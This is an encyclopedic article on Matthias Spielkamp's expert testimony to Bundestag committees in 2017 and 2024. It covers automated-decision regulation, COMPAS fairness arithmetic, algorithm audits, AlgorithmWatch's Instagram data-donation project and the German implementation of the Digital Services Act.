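# Matthias Spielkamp's expert testimony to German Bundestag committees on algorithms and AI

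## Spielkamp, AlgorithmWatch and the hearings on record

Matthias Spielkamp is co-founder and executive director of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation in Berlin and Zurich that investigates software which makes or prepares decisions about people. He came to the subject from journalism, having helped found the online magazine iRights.info and served for many years as its chief editor. According to CPDP's conference profile, *Matthias Spielkamp*, the organisation wants a world in which algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) strengthen justice, human rights, democracy and sustainability. Much of its work is research, including a survey of automated decisions in twelve countries with the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. Spielkamp presented this project in Dataharvest's *lets see the evidence where algorithmic decisions are used in real life*, a session at a 2019 conference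 for journalists. In *Stellungnahme zur Anhörung des Ausschuss für Digitales am 21. Februar 2024*, his colleague Pia Sombetzki (2024) writes that AlgorithmWatch is concerned with systems that decide automatically and systems that predict or predetermine what a human will decide. A system can therefore count as an automated decision system even if a person approves the result.

Spielkamp has advised the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, as an invited expert. Verbatim records document two appearances, one on AI and robotics in March 2017 and one on the law for enforcing the EU's platform rules in February 2024.

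### How a committee hears experts

Bundestag committees examine the bills that the plenary refers to them, and the rules of procedure also let them take up subjects of their own choosing. For either purpose, they can invite outsiders to a public session. Such sessions are a small part of their work. The digital committee's review of its four-year term, *Bilanz der Arbeit des Ausschusses Digitale Agenda* (2021), reports 85 meetings, of which eleven were public hearings or expert discussions.

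The German term for an invited expert is *Sachverständiger*. The parliamentary groups usually propose the experts, though the chair or the committee as a whole can add some. Because the selection is political, agreement or disagreement within a panel is weak evidence of how opinion is distributed in a profession.

Before the session the committee sends the experts a list of questions, which they normally answer in a written statement (*Stellungnahme*). The 2017 list, attached to the agenda in the Bundestag's *Mitteilung* (2017), had 17 numbered items, many containing several questions. Members asked how AI differs from machine learning, how democratic control over the ethical norms behind an algorithm might work, whether Europe needed an AI agency, who is liable when a self-learning machine does damage, and what would happen to highly qualified jobs in banks and insurance companies. No expert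 could cover all this in the five minutes allowed for an opening statement, so the detail is in the written answers. Even there, experts do not always answer every question. Sombetzki's text for the 2024 hearing deals with seven of the committee's questions, some of them together.

Members question the experts after the opening statements, and the format changed between the two hearings. According to the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 85. Sitzung* (2017), the verbatim record of the first hearing, members had three minutes each in the opening round to put questions to experts of their choice, who then had three minutes to reply. A second round followed in the order in which members asked to speak. By 2024, each parliamentary group had five minutes for questions and answers together, so a long question left less time for the answer. A gong sounded ten seconds before the end, according to the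 *Wortprotokoll der 57. Sitzung* (2024).

In both formats, members largely choose the topics after the opening, so an expert's replies are a poor guide to what he finds most important. Some replies are also improvised. When a member asked Spielkamp in 2017 about criminal liability for accidents caused by machines, he warned that he was describing a court case from memory. The 2017 Bundestag transcript also contains errors, several times printing "Bayes", the name of the statistician, where the speakers evidently said "bias".

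### March 2017: artificial intelligence and robotics

The first appearance was on 22 March 2017, at a public expert discussion (*Fachgespräch*) on "Artificial Intelligence and Robotics" held by the Committee on the Digital Agenda (*Ausschuss Digitale Agenda*) and chaired by the Christian Democrat Jens Koeppen. The committee had discussed the effects of robotics on work, the economy and society nine months earlier. This time it had no bill to consider, so its questions ranged widely, from the definition of AI to the merging of human bodies with machines.

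Five experts were on the list. Frank Kirchner headed the robotics centre of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) in Bremen. Fabian Westerheide, an investor, coordinated AI matters for the German start-up association. Raúl Rojas taught computer science at the Free University of Berlin and was still on his way when the session opened. Enno Park spoke for Cyborgs e.V., an association concerned with the merging of people and technology. The fifth was Spielkamp, whose organisation appears in the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2017) as "AlgorithmWatch gGmbH (i.G.)", a non-profit limited company still in formation. The list does not show which parliamentary group proposed each expert, so it is unclear which one proposed Spielkamp for this first invitation.

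In the other opening statements, Kirchner said he expected intelligent robots in everyday life within five to ten years, depending on the field. Westerheide ranked Germany fourth in the world in AI, behind the United States, China and England, and thought fourth place was worth little in a market where the first system to learn keeps its lead. Park, who hears with a cochlear implant, said his association had found security gaps in every implant it had examined so far and had taken control of one by radio with a laptop and a cheap chip.

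Spielkamp spoke last and began by apologising that AlgorithmWatch had sent its answers to the committee's questions to the wrong e-mail address, so the members would receive them later. He had read what the other experts had written and was pleased by their broad agreement on the opportunities of the technology and by how little alarmism he found. He called AlgorithmWatch "a still very young organisation" and used the rest of his time to discuss the effects of automated decisions on whole groups of people, a problem he thought the others had neglected.

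Three members then questioned him directly. Saskia Esken of the Social Democrats (SPD) asked how to check the ethics of programming and of the data algorithms work on. Dieter Janecek of the Greens asked at what point regulation should begin, and his party colleague Konstantin von Notz raised the point about criminal liability. On regulation, Spielkamp largely advised patience and more research.

### February 2024: the Digital Services Law

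By the second hearing there was a concrete law to discuss, the Digital Services Act (DSA). This EU regulation requires online services to act against illegal content, and the largest platforms must also address wider risks that their services create for society. It covers social networks, hosting companies, forums and online marketplaces, and has applied in full since 17 February 2024. The European Commission supervises the very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Smaller services answer to the authorities of the member state where they are based. Each state must name a Digital Services Coordinator, which organises supervision at home, takes complaints from users and works with its counterparts in other states. The DSA also gives researchers the right to access platform data so they can test what companies report about their own risks.

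An EU regulation applies without a national law to implement it, and mostly leaves member states to decide which authority does what. Germany settled this in the Digital Services Law (*Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz*, DDG). The plenary first debated the government's draft on 18 January 2024. The draft gave the role of coordinator to an independent unit within the Federal Network Agency (*Bundesnetzagentur*), the regulator for telecommunications and energy. It assigned special tasks to the authorities for youth protection, broadcasting and data protection, and designated the Federal Criminal Police Office to receive platforms' reports of suspected crimes. It also provided for fines of up to six percent of a company's annual turnover and for an advisory board (*Beirat*) of outside members, which Spielkamp later joined.

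This division of labour limited what any expert could achieve. Ralf Müller-Terpitz, a professor of public law in Mannheim, told the committee that the German legislature had very little room to make its own rules alongside the DSA. Expert advice could still change how well the authorities were equipped and how they would deal with complaints, researchers and the advisory board, but it could hardly change platforms' obligations to their users.

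The Committee on Digital Affairs (*Ausschuss für Digitales*), successor to the committee of 2017, held its hearing on 21 February 2024, four days after the DSA took full effect. The Green member Tabea Rößner chaired it. Germany had missed the deadline and had no coordinator with a legal mandate. The Network Agency was provisionally filling the role. According to one of the experts, it had already identified 4,501 services in Germany that might fall under the rules.

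Nine experts gave evidence. Footnotes in the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen, Interessenvertreter und anderen Auskunftspersonen* (2024) state who had proposed each of them.

| Expert | Organisation | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|
| Susanne Dehmel | Bitkom (digital industry association) | FDP (Free Democrats) |
| Lina Ehrig | Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) | SPD |
| Dirk Freytag | German Association for the Digital Economy (BVDW) | CDU/CSU (Christian Democrats) |
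| Tobias Mast | Leibniz Institute for Media Research | Greens |
| Ralf Müller-Terpitz | University of Mannheim | The chair |
| Tobias Schmid | Media authority of North Rhine-Westphalia | CDU/CSU |
| Matthias Spielkamp | AlgorithmWatch | Die Linke |
| Svea Windwehr | Society for Civil Rights (GFF) | SPD |
| Klaus Müller | Federal Network Agency | The committee |

Die Linke, the Left Party, had too few members at the time to form a full parliamentary group and held the lesser status of a *Gruppe*, but it could still name an expert. The AfD, a far-right party with full group status, is missing from the right-hand column.

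Die Linke invited Spielkamp, but he shared positions with other members of the panel. He adopted the position of Ehrig, an SPD nominee, on user complaints. He also sided with Müller-Terpitz, who was open to keeping a requirement from an older German law that platforms name a person in Germany to receive legal documents. The sharper disagreement was between the industry associations and the organisations that spoke for users. Dehmel warned against adding national rules on top of the European ones, and Freytag wanted a transition period of at least ten months. Ehrig wanted fines for platforms that handle users' reports slowly or carelessly, even if they had not done so persistently. Müller, whose agency would have to impose the fines, agreed that persistent offending should not be a condition.

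### Further hearings

Several biographies credit Spielkamp with a longer record of testimony. Green European Journal's *Matthias Spielkamp* says he testified on AI and robotics before "several committees", and Whistleblower-Netzwerk's *Matthias Spielkamp* says he did so at "several Bundestag hearings". The second hearing cannot explain the plural, because RightsCon's 2019 conference profile, *Matthias Spielkamp*, already uses it. The German text of that profile calls him a repeated expert at Bundestag hearings on subjects "including" AI and robotics. He may well have testified on other subjects too, perhaps copyright or journalism, on which he has written and edited books, and the English versions may have dropped the qualifier, though this is a guess.

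A search of Bundestag records from 2016 to 2026 found no third hearing on algorithms, platforms or AI with Spielkamp as an invited expert. The digital committee's review of the years 2017 to 2021 lists the subjects of its eleven public sessions, which included quantum computing, blockchain, Facebook's planned currency Libra and digital violence against women. None was about AI as such. The session closest to his field, on 10 April 2019, dealt with the manipulation of opinion online before the European elections, including the role of algorithmic selection. The review names few of the experts, so Spielkamp may have testified at one of these sessions. Other committees also held hearings.

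The Bundestag's inquiry commission on AI, made up of members of parliament and outside specialists, sat from 2018 to 2020. Spielkamp's name has not turned up in *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz*, which lists the members of its working groups. It is unclear whether the commission ever heard him as a guest, but it did receive research by AlgorithmWatch. In January 2019 the Algorithm Accountability Lab, a university research group, gave the commission a handout that cited their joint study on how far Google tailors search results to the individual user. The lab pointed out that people had argued about this for years without anyone measuring it.

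### Who wrote the statements

Spielkamp's statements at the two hearings are his own, although he mostly said "we" and meant AlgorithmWatch. In 2017, AlgorithmWatch answered the committee's written questions in its own name, so those answers count as the organisation's position.

The 2024 statement is easier to misattribute, because the Bundestag filed it under Spielkamp's name. Its title page names Pia Sombetzki, policy and advocacy manager at AlgorithmWatch, and is dated 16 February 2024, five days before the hearing. Spielkamp's opening remarks make the same main demands: a better complaints procedure, more money for research, a narrower list of crimes that platforms must report, and an advisory board with some influence. Sombetzki also asked for a research budget of at least three million euros and, in the medium term, a separate digital services agency. Neither demand appears in Spielkamp's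 opening remarks, in which he called the planned 300,000 euros a year far too little and gave the costs of AlgorithmWatch's own projects for comparison. His plea for the legal contact person in Germany is absent from her text.

Spielkamp's colleagues represented AlgorithmWatch on the EU's AI Act, the regulation closest to what he had discussed in 2017. Angela Müller was the invited expert on 26 September 2022, when the committee discussed the draft regulation and Germany's competitiveness in AI and blockchain (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 17. Sitzung*, 2022). Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann was the expert on 15 May 2024, at the session on national leeway in applying the Act (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 63. Sitzung*, 2024). The Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen, Interessenvertreter und anderen Auskunftspersonen* (2026) names Sombetzki for the hearing on the German implementing law on 23 March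 2026, and this time the written submission, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2026), was under her own name.

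## Which automated decisions need rules, and when

The committee had no bill before it in March 2017, and Spielkamp did not ask for one. According to the Bundestag transcript, he advised finding out where automated decisions do harm before writing general rules for them. His argument is spread across his opening statement, several replies and AlgorithmWatch's written answers.

### The argument of 2017

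Spielkamp considered most algorithms harmless. All software consists of them, so a law on algorithms in general would cover nearly everything a computer does. Most of these systems save people work or help in science and production, and he saw no significant effect on freedom or other basic rights. He agreed with Enno Park that a program that answers e-mails in seconds was not the problem. Systems that intervene far more seriously in people's lives needed attention, but he thought there were few examples so far.

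Spielkamp focused on whether a system ends in a "consequential decision" (*folgenschwere Entscheidung*). He used the word "decision" somewhat reluctantly, because machines have neither autonomy nor free will. The kind of technology did not matter to him. AlgorithmWatch's *Antworten auf den Fragenkatalog für das Fachgespräch zum Thema „Künstliche Intelligenz“* (2017) likewise advised legislators to ask which risks and benefits of automation mattered politically, rather than dwell on terms such as "machine learning".

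Spielkamp admitted that nobody yet had a list of criteria for telling consequential decisions from the rest. Without one, the category is close to circular, since decisions need public control because they are consequential and count as consequential because they need control. His examples help a little. They include decisions about a defendant's liberty, the policing of a neighbourhood and the news that reaches millions of people, but he did not say how many people a decision had to affect, or how seriously.

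He then argued that existing law does not address the collective effects of automated decisions, which can change life in a whole district without using anyone's personal data. Data protection law governs the use of personal data, and anti-discrimination law protects certain people and groups. AlgorithmWatch made the same point in its written answers and added that researchers had hardly studied such effects.

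From this he concluded that research should come first, and he wanted sociologists, philosophers and lawyers to do it alongside computer scientists. When the committee asked about a European AI agency, AlgorithmWatch proposed an institution to study how automated systems develop, because too little was known about their social aspects. Spielkamp told the members he saw "no concrete need for regulation" at the moment. In his closing statement he advised them to hold off on legislation for a while and watch what happened.

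A gap in the law's coverage of harm is at least as good a reason to legislate as to wait, so the gap alone does not support Spielkamp's conclusion. He also needed to show that premature rules would do more damage than a few years without rules, which he tried to do only at the end of the session.

### Where he would not wait

He made some exceptions. He said Parliament had to think now about who is responsible when partly autonomous technology causes an accident. He expected a solution for compensation, perhaps shared liability like that in road traffic. He also wanted close observation of autonomously controlled nanobots, or microscopic robots, in military use, so that politicians could step in if such systems were developed without anyone outside knowing what they did. In its written answers, AlgorithmWatch went further and called for legislation on medical and military uses that affect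 people's physical integrity. It did not answer the next question, about what form the legislation should take.

Spielkamp illustrated the liability problem with an accident near Aschaffenburg in Bavaria, which he recounted from memory. A driver had suffered a stroke, a heart attack or something similar. The lane-keeping assistant kept steering the car, which drove into the next town and ran over a woman and her child. Konstantin von Notz had asked what criminal law could do in such cases, since nobody can threaten an algorithm with prison. Spielkamp replied that the programmer, the modeller, the maker of the assistance system and the carmaker might all bear some responsibility, but that how to assign it was an unsolved question.

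The accident fits poorly into his main category. The lane-keeping assistant made no decision about the woman or the child and, by his account, kept the car in its lane, as designed. A function that looks harmless can therefore have fatal results, and a test that covers only consequential decisions would miss it. Treating liability separately was a reasonable way to handle this, but it means the category cannot serve as a general test of which systems are dangerous.

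### Policing a district, ranking the news

Spielkamp's main example of a collective effect was predictive policing. The police use software to estimate where crimes are likely and patrol those areas more heavily. This may make a district safer, but officers who patrol more also notice more offences, which enter the data for the next forecast. He feared that the process could reinforce itself until a district became a ghetto.

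A made-up example shows how the loop works. Suppose two districts have the same number of offences and each patrol records five a week. If six patrols go to the first district and four to the second, the police will record 30 offences in one and 20 in the other. Software that allocates patrols in proportion to recorded crime will again send six and four, and the records will seem to confirm that it was right. If it instead sends eight patrols to the first district and two to the other, the count becomes 40 to 10, although neither district has changed.

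The loop depends on offences that the police discover by being present, such as drug possession. It is much weaker for burglary, which victims usually report themselves, and predicting burglary was the main use of such software in Germany at the time. Spielkamp conceded that the example seemed far-fetched for Germany, though not for other countries. He cited no study of a district where the loop had occurred, so his example shows a plausible mechanism but not how common it is.

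The legal gap is also narrower than he suggested. The German constitution's guarantee of equal treatment binds the police even when they process no personal data. The harder problem is who can go to court over a forecast about a neighbourhood, because residents may be unable to show that it harmed them individually.

Facebook is a private company, and each user has a private contract with it, so Spielkamp had to justify any state intervention. He argued that Facebook's ranking of news also produces a collective good, a "partial public sphere" in which 25 million Germans took part, and that this gave the state grounds to regulate. He immediately added that he was not calling for regulation now and did not know what it should look like.

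The argument depends on the platform's size, because a forum with 500 members also ranks posts but is not a significant part of the public sphere. Spielkamp gave no threshold, though the Digital Services Act later set one for its strictest duties.

### Why two fair scores can disagree

Spielkamp explained his caution using an investigation by the US news organisation ProPublica into COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. According to Nature, judges in Broward County, Florida, used the program to help decide whether to release people before trial. For *Machine Bias*, ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested there in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was charged with new crimes over the next two years.

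The program wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk twice as often as white defendants, according to Massive Science. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that the program worked as intended and that Black defendants as a group scored higher because more of them reoffended. Spielkamp told the committee that there were "different truths" depending on which model of fairness one chose, and that the models could not be reconciled. He left out the details for lack of time.

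Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and that half of group A and 30 percent of group B will reoffend. The program treats both groups alike in two respects: in each, 70 percent of the people it flags as high-risk go on to reoffend, and it misses 30 percent of those who will.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Of these, flagged | 350 | 210 |
| All people flagged | 500 | 300 |
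| Flagged but do not reoffend | 150 | 90 |
| All people who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-alarm rate | 30% | 13% |

A high-risk label means the same in both groups, which is roughly what Northpointe meant by fairness. But a person in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as such a person in group B, and this was ProPublica's complaint. In general, if *p* is the share of people who reoffend, *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the program misses, then

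false-alarm rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − *m*).

If *v* and *m* are the same for both groups and *p* is not, the false-alarm rates must differ, unless the program never raises a false alarm or flags no reoffenders at all. A programmer can make the rates equal by requiring a higher score before flagging someone in group A, but then the label means different things in the two groups, or the program misses more reoffenders in one of them.

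Spielkamp was therefore right that no technical repair would satisfy everyone, but this does not clearly support his call for research before rules. Research can reveal the conflict, but someone still has to decide whether equal false alarm rates matter more than scores that mean the same thing for every group. For a criminal court, legislators or judges should decide that. Spielkamp came close to saying this himself three months later in MIT Technology Review's *Inspecting Algorithms for Bias* (2017), where he argued that societies, and not only the makers of algorithms, should make the value judgments that go into such systems. He also worried, in a passage that Pocket reposted, that the technology "could be demonized undeservedly".

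The scores have two other problems, whichever fairness measure one prefers. They were poor at predicting violent crime. According to ProPublica, only 20 percent of the people whom COMPAS expected to commit violent crimes did so. The data also counted new charges rather than new crimes, so if the police watch one group more closely, its reoffending rate will look higher than it is, much as in the example of the two districts.

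### Judges, hunger and closed areas

Late in the session, von Notz asked whether machines should be excluded on principle from some areas of life, and suggested the courts. Spielkamp did not want to name any, preferring to look at what developers were building and then decide which uses were acceptable. He said that ethical decisions must ultimately remain with a human, but that software could make legal decisions more consistent and therefore better.

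As evidence that judges need the help, Spielkamp cited a study in which judges ruled more harshly the longer they had gone without a meal break. This was evidently the 2011 analysis by Shai Danziger and two colleagues of about 1,100 rulings by Israeli parole boards. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65 percent to almost nothing over each session, then recovered after a break. Spielkamp described the rulings as appeal decisions and said the researchers had found no connection except the meal break, but they also found that earlier prison terms and the lack of a rehabilitation plan counted against release.

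The hunger explanation is also doubtful. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard pointed out in the same year that the order of cases was not random, because prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come last before a break. In 2016 Andreas Glöckner showed by simulation that much of the fall in favourable rulings could arise if judges avoid starting long cases shortly before a break, since favourable rulings take longer. Both criticisms had been published before the hearing, but nobody there raised them. Fabian Westerheide even supported Spielkamp, recalling a book by Malcolm Gladwell on the subject.

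Judges may well be inconsistent for other reasons, so Spielkamp's point could hold without the study. Von Notz raised a more basic objection. He asked whether a judgment must always be a human decision, even if a machine might decide more uniformly, and said that uniformity was not a criterion for him. The COMPAS case gives his doubt some support, because a program can consistently apply the same error to everyone.

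The other experts set different limits on automated decisions. Frank Kirchner wanted to keep machines out of politics because he thought human beings should organise themselves. Westerheide wanted a person to decide matters of life and death but welcomed more use of software in the law. Park would exclude almost nothing from automation, and proposed running a program alongside human judges for ten years and comparing the results.

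Spielkamp's insistence on a final human decision is less reassuring if people don't reliably question software's output, and Park (2017), in *Schriftlichte Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog für das Fachgespräch zum Thema „Künstliche Intelligenz*, doubted that they do. He described an insurance clerk who sees a number on the screen and, like most people, does not challenge it. He added that clerks work under time pressure and that asking questions disrupts the routine. He wanted independent bodies to which people could appeal against an automated decision.

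### The case for waiting

In his closing statement, Spielkamp gave a reason why early rules might do harm. He referred to the "Collingridge dilemma" and explained that building regulatory requirements into a system makes it more complex and therefore harder to control.

That can happen, but the dilemma David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) is about timing. While a technology is young, it is easy to change but its effects are hard to foresee. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is so established that changing it is slow and expensive. The early uncertainty supports Spielkamp's call for research, but the later difficulty of making changes counts against the patience he recommended. For example, a police force that has organised its patrols around a forecasting program for ten years will not give it up easily.

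Westerheide also opposed early regulation, though for economic reasons. He asked politicians to "fund more instead of regulating" and suggested a European investment fund of 50 billion euros. If Germany only tried to restrict AI, he said, it would always come last and would eventually have to live by the moral ideas built into other countries' systems. His argument has little bearing on Spielkamp's question, because a government can fund AI research and still restrict how courts use AI.

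Park proposed a more direct alternative, an agency that would first sort uses of AI into categories and then make recommendations. The agency would have produced the list of criteria that Spielkamp said was missing. Park preferred to set it up at EU level so that each country did not make its own rules. In writing, he was also more willing to legislate. He called for stricter rules on automated decisions that intervene in people's lives, such as the credit scores of the German agency Schufa, and thought only EU-level regulation was promising.

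### From patience to urgency

By 2022 AlgorithmWatch no longer advised patience. *Innovation ermöglichen und Vertrauen schaffen durch gute Regulierung*, its paper for an SPD policy convention, warned that it was dangerous to wait for the AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence that the EU was negotiating. Automated systems were already affecting many people in Germany, and the Act was likely to have loopholes, especially for simple software and national security. AlgorithmWatch therefore wanted public authorities to assess the effects of their systems before and during use, and to publish the results in a register.

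The paper also proposed changes to German equality law. Under the existing law, only the people affected can sue, and they often do not know that software has discriminated against them. An employer's program is not allowed to reject applicants for their age, but it can get much the same result by using their years of work experience. AlgorithmWatch wanted associations to have the right to sue on behalf of those affected, as Berlin already allowed in cases against public bodies. This right would also help with the collective effects raised in 2017, where an individual plaintiff is often hard to find.

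The organisation still held that risk depends on a system's purpose and context, whatever the technology. Angela Müller defended this view at the committee's hearing in September 2022. According to the Bundestag transcript, she cited a Dutch system that was technically very simple but that a court had stopped on human rights grounds. Patrick Glauner, who spoke for the German AI association, objected that the draft's definition was so broad that even a pocket calculator would count as AI. Joachim Bühler of the TÜV association, which represents technical inspection companies, found the draft less sweeping because only an estimated 5 to 15 percent of systems would count as high-risk. This fits Spielkamp's premise that most systems are harmless.

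AlgorithmWatch also dropped its position that no area should be closed to AI. Its entry in the Bundestag's lobby register, *KI-Verordnung Durchführungsgesetz* (2024), called for a national ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces, meaning systems that recognise people from a distance, for instance by their faces. Spielkamp was executive director throughout, but there is no record of whether he changed his mind or thought the period of watching had lasted long enough.

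### What the AI Act covers

The AI Act became law in 2024. It bans some uses, imposes extensive duties on high-risk systems, requires disclosure for certain others, such as chatbots, and leaves most of the rest alone. High-risk uses include analysing CVs, marking school exams and assessing loan applications (Euronews, 2025). Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* lists risk management, data quality and transparency among the duties. The high-risk list is the closest the law comes to the criteria that Spielkamp found lacking.

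Most of those duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. The leasing industry's association Leaseurope gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amendment also bans AI systems that generate depictions of child sexual abuse or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans are due to take effect on 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

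The Act covers Spielkamp's examples unevenly. It lists programs that estimate whether a person will reoffend as high-risk, or bans them if they rely on profiling alone. Facebook's ranking of news falls mainly under the DSA. The Act's provisions on crime forecasts concern individual people, so programs that only rank districts appear to fall outside them. If so, district ranking, the example he used to introduce collective effects in 2017, still largely lacks rules of its own.

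None of this shows that his testimony influenced the legislation. A search by document number found no later Bundestag document that cites AlgorithmWatch's 2017 written answers. The search was narrow, and members may have used the ideas without naming their source, but there is no evidence that they did.

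## Transparency, outside testing and access to platform data

Near the end of the 2017 hearing, Konstantin von Notz asked about transparency, and whether artificial intelligence should be labelled so that nobody mistakes a machine for a human. He was thinking of social bots, programs that pose as people on social media. In his answer, which did not address labels, Spielkamp objected that people often equate transparency with being able to look at the algorithm, which he called "pretty much nonsense", according to the Bundestag transcript. He said an algorithm is not intelligible in itself and is worth little without the data the system learned from or bases its decisions on. Saskia Esken had made the same point about data in her first question to him.

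Spielkamp wanted traceability (*Nachvollziehbarkeit*) instead. In everyday German the word means that one can follow a line of reasoning, but he used it more narrowly, to mean being able to find out which decision a system makes when it receives certain information and whether, for example, the decision is always free of discrimination. He disagreed with the frequent claim that machine learning had made this impossible, and said one could do it without disclosing the algorithm or having all the data.

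### Code, explanations and labels

Suppose a bank uses software to decide on loans. If it published the code, programmers could read how the software processes an application. If it explained individual decisions, a rejected customer could learn, for instance, that she had not been in her job long enough. If it only labelled the software, she would learn just that she had dealt with a machine. Traceability would let an outsider find out that the software approves a nurse earning 3,000 euros a month but rejects her once she moves to another postcode, even if nobody knew why.

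Explanations of single decisions are easy to fake. In *Remote Explainability Faces the Bouncer Problem* (2020), Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan compared a service that does this to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for their origin but tells them they have the wrong shoes. One guest cannot disprove this, but someone who watches the door all evening may notice others getting in with the same shoes. This is a good reason to examine patterns of decisions, as Spielkamp proposed.

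However, he was too dismissive of code. If a programmer wrote the rules by hand, a reader may find the line that deducts points for age. His objection is much stronger for systems that learn from data. When Twitter published much of the code behind its recommendations in 2023, it withheld the training data and the weights its models had learned, so outsiders could not calculate where a given post would appear.

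### A test with invented applicants

Testers could examine the bank's software by sending it 400 pairs of made-up loan applications. The two applications in each pair have the same income, job, debts and address. Only the first name differs, and sounds German in one and Turkish in the other. The results might look like this:

| Result | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both approved | 220 |
| Only the German-sounding name approved | 48 |
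| Only the Turkish-sounding name approved | 12 |
| Both rejected | 120 |

The software approves 67 percent of the applicants with German-sounding names and 58 percent of the others. If it always gives the same answer to the same application, the name alone changed the result in 60 pairs, 48 in favor of the applicant with the German-sounding name and 12 in favor of the other. If neither group were at a disadvantage, those pairs should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tests.

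The testers needed neither the code nor the bank's customer data, so Spielkamp was right that outsiders can prove unequal treatment. They would still not know its cause, which may be that the software learned from the past decisions of prejudiced clerks, or that it treats an unfamiliar name as a sign of missing information. They also would not know how many real customers are affected, because the bank's customers may differ from the invented ones.

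Finding no differences would prove less. Even if all 400 pairs had come out equal, the name could still matter in up to about 0.75 percent of similar applications, by the rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. The software could also disadvantage the same people through their postcode, which the testers kept constant within each pair. They could vary the postcode too, but they could not test every combination of details, since just 30 yes-or-no details allow more than a billion different applications. Outside tests therefore cannot establish that a system "always" decides without discrimination, which was the example Spielkamp himself used.

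### What testers miss from outside

Later research has strengthened the case for inside access. In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued that auditors who can only enter questions and read answers will overlook faults. With access to a model's internals, auditors can calculate which inputs are most likely to cause a failure instead of guessing. Documents about the training data and the development process help them find the cause. The paper is mainly about large AI models, but a loan program can also have rare errors that are hard to find among billions of possible inputs.

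Companies can also cheat on outside tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars detected when they were on a test bench and cleaned their exhaust properly only then. A bank that recognises a batch of invented applicants could do something similar. It might also prohibit such tests in its terms of use.

The AI Act combines the two approaches for high-risk systems. Supervisory authorities can demand the source code, but only if they need it to check compliance and if tests and documents were not enough. This is close to Spielkamp's order of priorities, although he did not mention code as a last resort.

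Paired applications are of little use for testing a social network, because it ranks posts according to each user's past behaviour and testers would have to invent whole histories. AlgorithmWatch instead asked real users to pass on what they saw, a method known as data donation.

### The Instagram project

AlgorithmWatch started its Instagram project in March 2020, and about 1,500 volunteers installed its browser add-on over the next 14 months. The add-on copied the posts in their feeds and sent them to a database.

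Nicolas Kayser-Bril reported the first results in *Undress or fail*. Twenty-six volunteers followed some of 37 professional content creators from 12 countries, mostly in food, travel, fitness, fashion and beauty. The team analysed 1,737 posts that these creators published between February and May 2020. Image-recognition software found women in bikinis or underwear, or bare-chested men, in 21 percent of them. In the volunteers' feeds, such posts made up 30 percent of the posts from the same accounts. Posts with scantily dressed women were 54 percent more likely to appear, and those with bare-chested men were 28 percent more likely. Pictures of food or landscapes were about 60 percent less likely to appear.

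Facebook (now Meta), which owns Instagram, replied that the research was flawed and that the company ranks posts by the content and accounts a user has shown interest in, not by "arbitrary factors like the presence of swimwear". Kayser-Bril answered that if personal taste explained the result, the feeds should have deviated in different directions, but most deviated in the same one. He also pointed to a Facebook patent for software that could take into account how undressed people in a photo were and how all users had reacted to similar pictures.

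A patent does not prove that a company uses the invention. Instagram might instead have favoured posts that already had many likes, and swimwear may attract more likes. Creators would notice little difference, but a regulator would need to know whether the software favours bare skin or popularity. Kayser-Bril conceded that no one could draw definitive conclusions without Facebook's internal data.

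### The AfD's posts

Spielkamp gave the committee a different result in 2024. According to the Bundestag transcript, he said the data showed that Instagram had systematically ranked the AfD's posts above those of the other parties before the 2021 federal election.

The newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung had based this analysis on an anonymised set of the donated data. It covered posts that hundreds of volunteers saw between 13 April and 13 July 2021, with the same number of accounts for each party. AlgorithmWatch's *Instagram algorithm* confirms that AfD politicians appeared much higher on average, but adds that this is far from proving that Instagram favours the far right. AfD politicians may have posted more faces and less text, and such posts seemed to rank higher regardless of party. In a similar project before the Dutch election of March 2021, AlgorithmWatch had found no advantage for the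 far right, but it had followed far fewer far-right politicians, and a few very active accounts dominated the data.

Spielkamp described the ranking correctly but left out the caveat, so members could easily have thought he meant that a political preference was built into the software. The published findings do not support that claim, which AlgorithmWatch made in *Facebook's gutting of CrowdTangle* when it wrote that Instagram "gave preference to right-wing content".

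### Facebook's pressure

In early May 2021, Facebook asked AlgorithmWatch for a meeting. AlgorithmWatch says Facebook told it that the project broke the company's ban on automated data collection, and that Facebook would have to move to "more formal engagement" if AlgorithmWatch did not resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue. On 13 July it ended the project and deleted its data, although its media partners kept anonymised versions.

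Spielkamp told the committee that AlgorithmWatch had stopped because it already had enough data to show the AfD result. In 2021, however, the organisation had said it stopped because it could not risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars. Both reasons may be true, but the second better explains why it gave up a working research tool ten weeks before the election.

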